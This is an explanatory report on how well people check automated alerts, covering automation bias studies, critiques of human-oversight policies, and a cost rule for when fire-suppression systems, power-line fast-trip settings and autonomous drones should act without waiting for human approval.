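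People who check alerts are sensible to give some weight to a computer that is nearly always right. But their answers then come partly from the computer, which is a problem when an organisation treats those answers as a separate check. The problem is worse when the pictures are harder to judge. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the face. People may well also rely more on the computer when looking for smoke in haze or a gun in a dark picture, although nobody seems to have tested this.

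### Stricter software leaves harder mistakes

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of whether people can catch real machine errors. The researchers ran four commercial face recognition algorithms on nearly nine million pairs of photographs of different people and collected the pairs that each algorithm would wrongly match. They showed these false matches, mixed with some correct ones, to 801 untrained reviewers. Each reviewer judged 12 pairs without seeing the algorithm's decision, and most took less than a minute per pair.

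The reviewers caught some of the false matches at every security setting, so the check was useful. They caught fewer at stricter settings, because those settings remove the easy mistakes and leave only the closest lookalikes. The researchers chose the highest-scoring false matches within each range, so reviewers should do somewhat better on typical false matches.

A strict threshold can let fewer mistakes through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so a higher catch rate is not in itself a reason to loosen the threshold. Among nine million pairs, a loose threshold with a false-match rate of one in 1,000 gives 9,000 false matches, and a strict one with a rate of one in a million gives nine. If reviewers caught 80% of the false matches at the loose threshold and half of those at the strict one, they would let through 1,800 mistakes at the loose threshold and four or five at the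 strict one.

Reviewers also did better with some of the four algorithms than with others, even though all four were about equally accurate. An agency buying a detector should therefore test it together with the people who will check its alerts. For example, if one product makes 60 mistakes and reviewers catch half, 30 get through. A product that makes 100 mistakes is the better choice if reviewers catch 90 of them, because only 10 get through.

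### How often do people follow current AI when it is wrong?

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, though using the AI still improved their performance overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Fewer than 10% of cases in either group counted as automation bias, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

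Doctors did far worse in a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the error was a false statement or an important omission.

One likely reason for the gap is that the West Point participants identified the object before seeing advice that might contradict them, while the doctors started from a finished draft and had to notice its errors. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, but alert reviewers work more like the doctors, because they see the detector's result before making their own judgment.

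Reviewers can do as much harm by rejecting correct alerts as by accepting false ones. With a wildfire camera, rejecting a correct alert means ignoring a real fire. The West Point result also points to this risk, which discussions of automation bias tend to leave out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Alert screens should therefore make rejecting an alert as easy as approving it. If approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason, reviewers will be more inclined to approve.

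The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people relied more on automation when they were hurried. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but there may have been too few cases to detect a change. Hurried participants did move closer to the AI's wrong answers, so their mistakes may have become more serious.

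### Checking for unfair advice

Overseers may also be expected to notice when a system discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

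In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Both statements can be true if the professionals followed the two systems equally rarely. In that case, people applied their own preferences whatever the AI recommended, so automation bias was not the main problem.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters removed much of the gender unfairness from an AI's lists of candidates. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 for gender fairness, where a higher score means a fairer list. Recruiters' review raised the score to 0.791, but recruiters who searched on their own reached 0.813, so the AI's list still made the result less fair. The fairest choices came from recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for themselves.

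An alert reviewer can rarely detect this kind of unfairness. Someone who sees one false match of a Black passer-by has no way to know that eight of the last ten false matches were also of Black people. Finding that pattern requires statistics on many alerts, which the organisation has to collect.

### Are people and AI better together?

A person and a machine together do better than either alone if the person corrects the machine's mistakes and defers to it when their own judgement is wrong. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the few available studies of face matching show that such teams fall well short of this. The algorithm helps people notice rare mismatches but also biases them.

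Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly found, across 106 experiments in many fields, that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest in decision-making tasks. But when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both. A likely reason is that someone who is better at a task can more easily tell when the machine is wrong.

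Comparing the human-machine team with its better member alone is a strict test for alert systems. The detector watches every camera and the reviewer looks at a few pictures a day, so neither could do the other's job. A more useful test is whether adding the reviewer reduces false alarms by more than it increases missed events.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on such controlled studies or on purely conceptual arguments. Unlike a volunteer who judges 12 pairs of faces, a real reviewer may be bored after six hours, have a supervisor asking for faster decisions, and make a mistake that sends someone to prison. Some of these differences would make real reviewers less careful and others more so.

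### Do explanations help?

Showing reviewers why the machine raised an alert may not make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. With a display that listed every step, participants missed small errors that had large consequences. With a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

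More confidence without more accuracy is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague. The extra speed still has some value, because a reviewer who is equally accurate in less time can check more alerts or spend the time saved on the difficult ones.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers with help from an AI that was right most of the time. It concludes that it is difficult to give these people meaningful help. Explanations may work better when they point to something the person can check. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that parole decisions were fairer when people saw explanations about fairness. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a rough measure because people should agree with the AI when it is right.

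A box around suspected smoke is an explanation that a reviewer can check in a second. French operators disagreed about whether to have one. None of these experiments compared alerts with and without a box, so they don't show which operators were right.

### Ben Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms that an agency might otherwise not dare to use.

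Working conditions add to the problem. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). The passport tests, the planted errors and the hiring experiment support his first point.

The main objection is that people's ability to oversee varies greatly with the task. An official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime can't see whether it will come true. A dispatcher reviewing a smoke alert can zoom in on the hillside, and a safety officer can often see that a student is holding a packet of crisps. People seem to check well when they can see the answer or have information that the machine lacks. Live face recognition falls in between. Over a year, London officers' checks prevented four of the ten stops that false alerts could have caused.

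If the detector stays the same, defenders of oversight are right that an imperfect check is better than none. But Green argues that the check changes what an agency is willing to install. In the invented camera network, the operator tolerates 144 false alarms a day because it expects reviewers to reject 95% of them, leaving about seven. If reviewers reject only 70%, about 43 get through each day. With wildfire detection, crews would make many wasted trips. With a gun detector, police could confront dozens of innocent people a day.

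Green proposes that agencies justify their use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public then review and approve the justification. An agency could gather that evidence by testing its reviewers on real alerts. Public review is slower and more political, and would be hard to require for every software change. But before signing a contract for a gunshot detector, a city could reasonably publish how often trained listeners reject alerts caused by fireworks.

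### Choosing and training reviewers

Choosing better reviewers may be the cheapest remedy. In the passport study, staff scored between 20% and 85%, and White and colleagues note that such differences are stable across tests. They recommend selecting staff by testing them on the actual task. The seven examiners' higher scores fit this idea, although nobody knows how much of their advantage came from talent and how much from training. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* extends this approach by examining which passport staff should check the lists and how to select them.

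Practice alone did little for the ordinary staff, probably because they seldom learnt whether they had been right. White and colleagues cite other experiments in which feedback on each decision improved face matching. Emergency services could easily give such feedback for approved alerts, since the crew finds out whether there was a fire. But a reviewer who dismisses real smoke learns of the mistake only if someone later connects a phone call with the rejected picture, so software should search for those connections automatically.

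Overseers also need to know what their job is. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants who were supposed to oversee an AI that marked students' tests mostly started marking all the tests themselves. Some then suggested concentrating on the cases that mattered most, such as unusual answers or marks that would make a student fail. Alert reviewers could likewise spend longer on alerts that come from cameras with a history of mistakes or that would send armed police.

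### Judging before seeing the answer

If the machine's answer shifts people's judgement, they could give their own answer before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

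This is harder to arrange for alerts, because a reviewer who receives one already knows what the detector found. An operator could mix flagged pictures with an equal number of unflagged ones, but that would double the time spent checking. It would take less time to hide the detector's score and box until the reviewer has recorded a first impression. Howard and colleagues mention that examiners could decide independently and someone else could combine their answer with the algorithm's, but that suits a criminal investigation better than a fire.

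### Fewer alerts and shorter shifts

At the Cannes film festival, alarms came too fast to check properly, which makes workload limits easy to justify. The experiments don't give a safe number of alerts per hour, and that number depends on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes two minutes, 30 alerts fill a reviewer's hour, so an operator who wants reviewers to have some spare time should plan for perhaps 15.

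Computer security teams have the same problem and have tried many ways to reduce it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 main studies of software that filters alerts, ranks them or groups those with a common cause. Grouping seems especially useful for cameras, since one bank of fog can trigger alerts from 20 cameras.

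*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes measuring how busy each person is and sending reviews to those with spare attention. The idea is sensible, but close monitoring has drawbacks. For example, a reviewer who feels watched may hurry to look efficient.

Mackworth's experiments give some support to rotation. Cadets who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. A control room that copied this exactly would need about ten employees per seat instead of five. It could avoid most of the extra staffing cost by giving reviewers other work between watches, such as updating records or calling back witnesses.

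### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can reduce either false alarms or missed fires, depending on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table is based on the invented network's alerts and reviewer error rates, and on the assumption that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | False alarms passed on per day | Real fires rejected per year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7.2 | 66 |
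| Both must approve | 0.36 | 130 |
| One approval is enough | 14 | 1 |

Requiring two people to approve an alert makes sense when it could lead to an arrest, and EU law has such a rule for some uses of face recognition. For wildfires, it would usually be better to respond if either of two people approves the alert, because 14 wasted trips a day across a large network do less harm than 65 extra missed fires a year.

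In practice, the gains from a second reviewer will be smaller. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs matched faces no better than their better member did alone, or did worse than two independent judges would be expected to. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The second reviewer should at least answer before hearing the first one's answer.

A computer can be the second reviewer, but it may have different weaknesses from a person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models checking clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing what was missing. Five kinds of fix, including extra votes and better instructions, did not make the models good enough to use on single notes.

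### Planting test alerts

Operators can test their reviewers by adding alerts with known answers to the normal queue. Airports do this with X-ray screeners, whose machines sometimes show a fake weapon in the image of a real bag. White and colleagues suggest the same for passport checks, where real fraud is too rare to show how often staff miss it.

If a reviewer approves all of 150 planted pictures of real smoke, the operator can be 95% confident that the reviewer rejects fewer than 2% of such pictures. Planting five a day takes a month and adds only 3% to the invented network's alerts. It may also help the reviewer stay attentive by giving them something to find, and it allows immediate feedback. The pictures must be as difficult as those the detector produces, and some should be false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who approves everything would get a perfect score.

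A planted alert must never reach anyone who might act on it. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, so a planted alert sent through the same channels could have brought police to a school. The software should show a planted alert only on the reviewer's screen and reveal that it was a test as soon as the reviewer answers.

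## When should a system act without waiting for a person?

A system should act without waiting for a person when the delay would do more harm than the false alarms a person would catch. A sprinkler should open on its own because it rarely opens by mistake, and a fire can quadruple in size while someone walks to the room. A gun detector should not send armed police on its own, because it flags harmless objects and a mistake could kill a student.

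### Weighing the check against the delay

Suppose a smoke detector in a storeroom can either turn on a water spray by itself or first alert a guard to check a camera. The table lists what the owner needs to know, with invented values.

| Term | Meaning | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the alert is real | Varies |
| v | Cost of the check itself | $5 |
| r | Share of false alarms the guard rejects | 95% |
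| m | Share of real alerts the guard wrongly cancels | 2% |
| C | Cost of responding to a false alarm, here soaked stock | $20,000 |
| L0 | Loss from a real fire if the spray starts at once | $10,000 |
| L1 | Loss if the spray starts after the check | $40,000 |
| L2 | Loss if the spray never starts | $1,000,000 |

If the spray starts at once, an alert costs pL0 + (1 − p)C on average. If the guard checks first, it costs v + p[(1 − m)L1 + mL2] + (1 − p)(1 − r)C, because the guard confirms most real fires late, cancels a few of them, and lets some false alarms through. Comparing the two costs gives the rule. Acting at once is better when:

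p[(L1 − L0) + m(L2 − L1)] + v > (1 − p)rC

The left side is the average cost of checking. It includes the damage a fire does during the delay (L1 − L0), the extra damage from real fires that the guard cancels, and the guard's time. The right side is the cost of the false responses that the check prevents.

In the storeroom, the delay costs $30,000 per real fire, and the guard's mistakes add an average of $19,200. The guard is right about 98% of real fires, but each mistake is so expensive that mistakes still cost almost two-thirds as much as the delay.

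Checking costs as much as it saves when p is about 28%. If only 6% of alerts are real, as in the invented camera network, checking costs about $3,000 per alert and saves nearly $18,000, so the guard should look first. If half of the alerts are real, checking costs about $25,000 and saves $9,500, so the spray should start at once. The owner therefore needs to know the detector's precision, and overall accuracy is not a substitute.

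At night, when the guard's desk is empty, a system that waits for approval never responds. This has the same effect as rejecting every false alarm and every fire, so r and m are both 100%. The break-even probability then falls to 2%, and the spray should start automatically for the same alert that a guard should check during the day. This is a good argument for a system that requests approval first but acts if nobody answers.

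A milder response also needs less evidence. If a false alarm did $2,000 of damage instead of $20,000, perhaps because the spray covered only one aisle, acting at once would be better whenever p exceeded about 4%. An engineer who can't make the detector more precise may still be able to reduce the damage from false alarms.

### How fast the loss grows

The storeroom's loss rises from $10,000 to $40,000 during the check because the example uses fire engineers' usual assumption that a fire's heat output grows with the square of time. If the detector raises the alert after one minute and the guard takes another minute to check, the time since ignition doubles, so the heat output quadruples. On the standard "fast" curve, it rises from about 170 to 680 kilowatts.

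The percentage increase in a fire's size understates the harm of a late check. If the detector takes four minutes to respond, a one-minute check makes the fire 56% bigger, but this adds about 1,500 kilowatts, three times as much as the same check would add if the detector responded after one minute.

The curve also shows that faster detection can make time for a human check. If a detector raises the alert after 30 seconds instead of 60, a guard has half a minute to look, and the water still starts no later than it would have with the slower detector and no guard. An owner who buys a faster detector can use the time saved to start the water sooner or to have a guard check the alert, but not both.

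Heat output is only a rough guide to loss. A fire may do little extra damage for two minutes and then reach the next rack of shelves, and a room can suddenly burst into flame from wall to wall. The curve also stops applying when the fire runs short of fuel or air. Anyone using the rule should consider both how fast the fire grows and what lies next to its likely source.

### Sprinklers

Having a person check before an ordinary sprinkler opens would prevent almost no accidental releases. A common bulb bursts at 68°C, a temperature that steam, dust and burnt toast don't produce at the ceiling. An often-quoted industry estimate is that a manufacturing defect opens one head in 16 million each year. Frost or a forklift hitting a head more often causes accidental releases, and a guard watching a camera couldn't stop those.

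A false release also does limited damage, because the heads in this type of system open individually rather than all at once. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the American sprinkler standard, reports that sprinklers operate in about nine in ten reported fires large enough to trigger them, and that a single head is usually enough. When sprinklers fail, it is most often because someone had shut the system off.

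People still make the decisions before and after the fire. A designer chooses the temperature rating and keeps water away from places where it would make things worse, such as a store of metals that react with it. The owner has to keep the valves open. Firefighters decide when to close them. Until then the water keeps running, even if the fire is out.

### Gas that can kill the people it protects

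Server rooms, archives and ships' engine rooms often have gas fire-suppression systems because water would ruin the contents or couldn't reach the fire. Carbon dioxide is effective and cheap, but flooding a room with it typically requires a concentration of at least 34%, and half that concentration can kill a person within minutes.

The usual design gives people time to get out. The control panel waits for two detectors to signal a fire, then sounds an alarm and starts a countdown, often of about 30 seconds. Anyone who sees that there is no fire can hold down an abort switch, which holds back the gas for as long as they press it. The system releases the gas unless someone intervenes, so the human role is a veto.

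If the alert comes one minute after a fast fire ignites, the fire more than doubles during the thirty-second countdown. But the countdown makes C much lower by giving people time to leave. A false discharge can kill someone in an occupied room, while in an empty room it only requires a refill and interrupts work for a while. The countdown is worth having even if nobody investigates the alert, because people can leave without knowing whether it is real. However, it doesn't help anyone who is trapped, unconscious or out of earshot.

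In *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), the US Environmental Protection Agency found reports of 51 accidents since 1975 in which discharges from carbon dioxide fire suppression systems killed 72 people. Many happened during maintenance, when workers were in the room and no fire was burning. In 1998, workers at a US government laboratory in Idaho disabled a system electronically but did not physically block the gas. While they were shutting off electrical equipment, the system discharged without a warning alarm and killed one of them.

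The abort switch would have been little use there, because there was no countdown during which to press it. A valve that a worker closes and padlocks before going in doesn't depend on the alarm, the software or anyone's reactions. A different gas is better still, because several newer agents put out fires at concentrations that people can breathe for a few minutes, which lowers C for every false alarm. People still decide whether to hold the abort switch, when to lock off the gas and when the room is safe to enter again.

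### Power lines that switch themselves off

When a branch touches a power line or a wire falls, the current can throw sparks into dry grass before anyone can look at a screen. California's utilities therefore use "fast-trip" settings, which make the protective devices on a line more sensitive in fire weather. The devices cut the power within a tenth of a second, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, an explanation by the state's utility regulator, the CPUC.

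Human checking has no value at that speed, because the grass will either have caught fire or not before a dispatcher can look. L1 is therefore practically the same as L2. The utility can only choose between cutting the power on weak evidence and leaving it on.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest utility in northern California, first tried the settings in 2021 and can now use them on 46,000 miles of line that serve about 2 million customers. Each day it checks conditions against set criteria and turns the settings on only where the fire risk is high enough. *ISM Status Update Report 7* (2025), by Filsinger Energy Partners, the consultancy that monitors PG&E's safety for the regulator, gives the figures for January to July of each year.

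| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages while the settings were on | 964 | 731 | 1,108 | 1,186 |
| Customers who lost power | 852,179 | 689,082 | 925,215 | 925,505 |
| Average minutes without power | 181 | 204 | 156 | 141 |
| Reportable ignitions on those lines | 17 | 7 | 22 | 10 |

The customer totals count someone who loses power three times as three customers. Crews found no cause for about a third of the 2025 outages. Animals caused 16%, faulty equipment 15%, and trees and other plants 11%. PG&E's own work caused another 14%, sometimes without the crew noticing.

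### How many fires do the settings prevent?

PG&E has put the reduction in ignitions at 65%, 69% and 72% in different documents, all compared with 2018 to 2020. The first two figures adjust for weather. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) gives 65% in its summary and 69% in the main text, and attributes the higher figure to PG&E rather than to an independent calculation.

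A comparison with earlier years can't isolate the effect of the settings, because PG&E has also buried lines, cut back trees and switched off power ahead of dangerous winds. In its *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026), the company credits the recent decline mainly to the planned shutoffs and the fast-trip settings together. The yearly counts also vary widely, rising from seven ignitions to 22 and then falling to ten. A large reduction from the settings is still plausible, because cutting the power sooner leaves less energy in the spark.

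If the settings prevented 65% to 69% of ignitions, there would have been around 30 in early 2025 without them, instead of ten. The 1,186 outages would then have prevented about 20 ignitions, or one for every 60 outages. Customers spent about 2.2 million hours without power, roughly 110,000 for each ignition prevented. Assuming each of those hours cost a customer $10, preventing one ignition cost about $1.1 million. The real cost was somewhat lower, because some of these outages would have happened under the normal settings too.

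That cost is worth paying to prevent a rare disaster, but not a typical ignition. Of PG&E's 57 reportable ignitions in high-risk districts in 2025, only one burnt ten acres or more. But in 2021 a tree touching a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burnt nearly a million acres. If one in 100 prevented ignitions would have become a fire that did $1 billion of damage, preventing an ignition saves $10 million on average, about nine times what it costs. The case for the settings therefore depends on how likely an ignition is to become a disaster, which nobody can estimate well from a few years of data.

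PG&E reports a figure closer to p for a related system, which detects fallen wires that carry too little current to trip the usual devices. The system cut the power 217 times in 2025. After inspecting the lines, PG&E judged that 45 of these shutoffs (21%) had probably prevented an ignition, up from 15% the year before. About four needless shutoffs for each useful one is easy to defend when a wire is lying in dry grass, but it would be a poor record for a system that sent police to people's homes.

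The company is testing even faster settings on ten circuits, for use only in extreme conditions. These settings clear a fault in four cycles of the alternating current (0.07 seconds) instead of nine (0.15 seconds). This cuts the energy of the fault by up to 55%, but the devices will probably react to more faults that would have passed harmlessly.

### People decide when the power comes back

Switching a line off is automatic, but a crew normally inspects the line before switching it on again. This inspection accounts for most of the time that customers spend without power, and it sometimes fails. Of 39 ignitions that PG&E investigated between March and September 2025, five probably began when someone restored power to a line that vegetation had damaged. In its review of the year, the company found three cases in which the inspection had not prevented this.

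Crews have a reason to hurry, because outages count against the utility's reliability record. Filsinger Energy Partners checks some of the fastest restorations for signs that crews skipped the inspection. About 20 cases in its 2025 report appeared to follow the rules.

PG&E has also tried requiring less checking when the risk is lower. If rain has fallen since the company turned the settings on, a crew with an updated forecast may restore the power without inspecting the line, and the line switches off again if the fault is still there. PG&E used this method successfully 11 times in 2025. Two of the outages lasted less than five minutes and the other nine averaged 21 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for fast-trip outages in general. A mistake does less damage when the grass is wet, so less checking makes sense, but 11 cases can't show how often the method might start a fire.

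### Drones that launch on an alert

After an alert, a drone can fly out and look, or it can try to put the fire out. Sending it to look does little harm if the alarm is false, so it needs little evidence. In the invented camera network it would mean 144 needless flights a day, which might be tolerable over a forest but would be a nuisance and an invasion of privacy over back gardens. A close thermal image from the drone also improves the human check, because it gives the dispatcher new evidence instead of a second look at the same haze.

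Launching a police drone and deciding what it does next need separate rules. Some American departments send drones from rooftop stations to emergency calls, generally with a remote pilot in charge. If a gunshot sensor launched one automatically, officers could see the street before they arrived, which might prevent a needless confrontation. But if the drone then followed whoever was running away, that person would come under suspicion because of a sound that might not have been a gunshot.

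Wildfire XPRIZE, a competition with an $11 million purse, tested whether machines could do the whole job. In June 2026 its finalists had to find a fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres near Nenana, Alaska, and put it out within ten minutes of ignition, without disturbing decoys such as barbecues and campfires. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) describes how each system was meant to do this without human intervention:

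- Dryad Networks, a German company, uses solar-powered sensors that detect gases from smouldering wood. A drone with an infrared camera then looks for the fire, and another drops water on it.
- AURA Foresight puts cameras on raised platforms. A small drone checks each suspected fire with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder, and software then coordinates larger drones carrying water.
- Anduril, an American defence company, combines a sensor tower with aircraft that search from above. Once the software accepts a fire as real, the nearest drone flies there, confirms the position and drops balls of retardant.

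In all three designs, a machine verifies the original alert using different evidence. This removes the wait for a dispatcher but leaves nobody to notice a mistake that both sensors share.

### What happened in Alaska

Nobody won the grand prize. In *How to win an XPRIZE*, Mouallem reports from the site that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires and had less than two hours of its eight-hour trial left for a third attempt. Three other teams had withdrawn by then. One of them, a partnership between high school students and drone companies, lacked the aviation regulator's approval for its water capsule.

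XPRIZE (2026) nevertheless awarded $3.5 million for partial successes. Anduril got $2.2 million, including a $1 million bonus for rapid and precise detection. Dryad got $800,000 and AURA got $500,000. The announcement credits AURA with detecting a fire within the ten minutes and Dryad with showing "end-to-end autonomy". It doesn't give how many fires each team found or put out, or how many decoys their drones attacked, so nobody outside the competition can estimate p, r or m for any of the systems.

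Distance alone makes the task hard. If detection and verification take three minutes, a drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour has seven minutes left and can travel 8.4 kilometres, which lets it reach an area of about 220 square kilometres around its base. Covering the whole site then requires at least five bases. If both steps together take six minutes, it requires at least 14. Longer verification therefore means buying more drones as well as giving the fire more time to grow.

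A drone also has to arrive while the fire is small, because it can't carry enough to put out an established one. Once the fire has grown, L0 is nearly as high as L2, so sending the drone achieves almost nothing. This need for speed favours acting without waiting for a dispatcher. But a drop on a false alarm can hit a hiker, and a drone in the wrong place can force a firefighting plane to stay away.

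During the trials, people chose where to put the sensors, an Alaskan drone centre managed the airspace, and volunteers stood beside the fires to put out any that the machines missed. A fire agency using such a system would still have to decide where drones may fly and drop water, when to ground them for crewed aircraft, and when to send firefighters as well.

### Harm that the rule averages away

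The rule adds up expected costs, so it treats a one in 1,000 chance of a death as equivalent to a certain sum of money. An owner might accept that for a sprinkler, but the rule works poorly when the probabilities are guesses and the harm is irreversible. If false alarms are ten times as frequent as estimated, soaked stock will cost the owner ten times as much as expected. Insurance can pay for that, but correcting the estimate later can't help someone who has suffocated.

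One remedy is for the system to immediately take the steps that are easy to undo and leave people time to decide on those that are hard to reverse. A gun detector could automatically lock an outer door, provided that people can still get out, while a person decides whether to call armed police. A gas system can close doors and stop fans at the first alert but release no gas until the countdown ends.

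Force against people is different for another reason. Under the rule, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any harm to an innocent person. Most people don't accept this when the harm is having guns pointed at a student, because someone who has done nothing wrong is owed a reason for it, and a benefit on average doesn't count as one. Human approval seems necessary here even where the rule would support acting immediately. It is not sufficient, because the police stop at Kenwood High School happened after reviewers had already cancelled the alert.

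### Who pays for the false alarms

The owner of the storeroom pays for both the fire and the soaked stock. With fast-trip settings, the utility avoids the enormous cost of starting a wildfire, but its customers lose power. Many of them live in the places that would burn, so they benefit too, but the outages are unevenly spread. PG&E says that more than half of the customers covered had no outage while the settings were on in 2024. Others had several. A short outage is a nuisance in most homes, but it is an emergency for someone who relies on an electric breathing machine, and nobody can warn that person beforehand.

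PG&E has tried to reduce this burden. In 2025 it provided about 3,700 portable and permanent batteries to customers at risk, though the settings cover 2 million. It also adds switches that divide the lines into shorter sections, so a fault cuts off fewer homes. The average number of customers affected by an outage fell from 943 in the first seven months of 2023 to 780 in the same period of 2025.

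Customers have had less say in how the utility should balance risk against reliability. Local energy agencies and a group representing rural counties asked the regulator in 2022 to adopt rules for the settings, and the three big utilities opposed the request. The regulator held a workshop in 2023. In CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2025), staff still described the formal guidance as limited and noted that utilities have no general duty to report these outages separately, although PG&E must report on its own programme.

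### When thousands of devices share a fault

The rule applies to one alert at a time, as if mistakes were spread evenly. If a thousand lines each switch off by mistake once a year, repair crews have about three needless inspections a day. If all of them switch off in the same hour, the average number of mistakes is the same, but some customers will wait for days.

In December 2024 PG&E found that a faulty component in some of its line-switch controllers could make the switches open or close without a command. About 2,600 of these controllers were in service, half of them on lines important to the fast-trip programme. The company had recorded six such incidents since 2022, none of which started a fire, and suspected that water was the cause. A switch that closes by itself could send power back into a fallen wire, so PG&E sent workers to open the line by hand after a switch had operated, until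 it had replaced the circuit boards. By mid-September 2025 it had fixed about 2,200 controllers, including all those on the important lines, but one switch with a new board had also operated without a command, for a different reason.

The way PG&E's crews stored certain fuses did more damage. They kept them in their trucks without the original packaging, and damp got in. The fuses are meant to extinguish an electrical arc, but a damp one can catch fire. In 2023, 19 failed and caused 16 ignitions. When PG&E tested about 560 fuses from its trucks, roughly 30% showed signs of water. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that after PG&E threw out the badly stored fuses, it recorded no such ignitions in 2024 or the first seven months of 2025.

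Even simple devices can share a fault. In 2001 an American manufacturer agreed to replace about 35 million sprinkler heads whose rubber seals could stop them from opening. Software can spread a fault faster than a factory can, because one update can change every detector on the same night. An operator can limit the danger by updating a few sites first and by keeping a different kind of detector as a backup, such as ordinary heat detectors alongside a video system.

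### Operators who are out of practice

If a system acts alone in ordinary cases, people take over only in unusual ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves them with the hardest part of the job, for which they are least prepared. Skills fade without use. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, and may need time to work out what is happening when action is urgent. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learnt from running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

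People who work with the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training. Suppose a gas system starts its countdown once in ten years. Most employees will never have seen this, and whoever is nearest will have 30 seconds to decide whether to leave or hold down the abort switch. A dispatcher whose software has sent engines to every fire for five years will be in a similar position when it fails on the worst day for fires that summer.

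Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift or, where that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A fire agency could have dispatchers work one shift a month without automatic dispatch during a quiet time of year. Responses would be somewhat slower on those days, and the agency can estimate the delay from its own response times. Without this practice, the agency won't learn how much skill its staff have lost until they need it.

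Loss of skill matters most where a person is the backup for a machine that does the same task. The argument is weaker for a sprinkler, because nobody has to be ready to trigger it by hand, and firefighters practise putting out fires anyway.

### Can people control a machine that acts alone?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, argues that having a person at a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The paper, written with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind, sets two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise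 their own moral responsibility for the results.

A sprinkler does well on tracking, although it responds only to temperature. People want water on a fire and nowhere else, and in an ordinary room a ceiling at 68°C nearly always means fire. The designer makes this crude device adequate by choosing where to put it. In a room with an industrial oven, the oven's heat would set off the same bulb, so the designer would need one with a higher rating. A sprinkler also meets the tracing condition if a competent engineer chose it and someone maintains it. It fails that condition if the building's owner doesn't know that the valve is shut.

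An automatically launched drone has a harder task because many more facts matter outdoors. A drone that only observes should stay on the ground if a helicopter is nearby, and perhaps if the smoke comes from a burn that the fire service has approved. It can respond to these reasons only if it receives air traffic data and a list of planned burns. A drone that drops water also has to tell a campfire from a wildfire. The decoys in Alaska were meant to test this, but the published results don't show whether any of the finalists can do it reliably.

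Tracing is also harder, because someone at the fire agency has to know roughly when the detector fails, and that knowledge goes out of date whenever the supplier retrains the software. Naming an officer on the form doesn't meet the condition if the officer has never seen the error rates.

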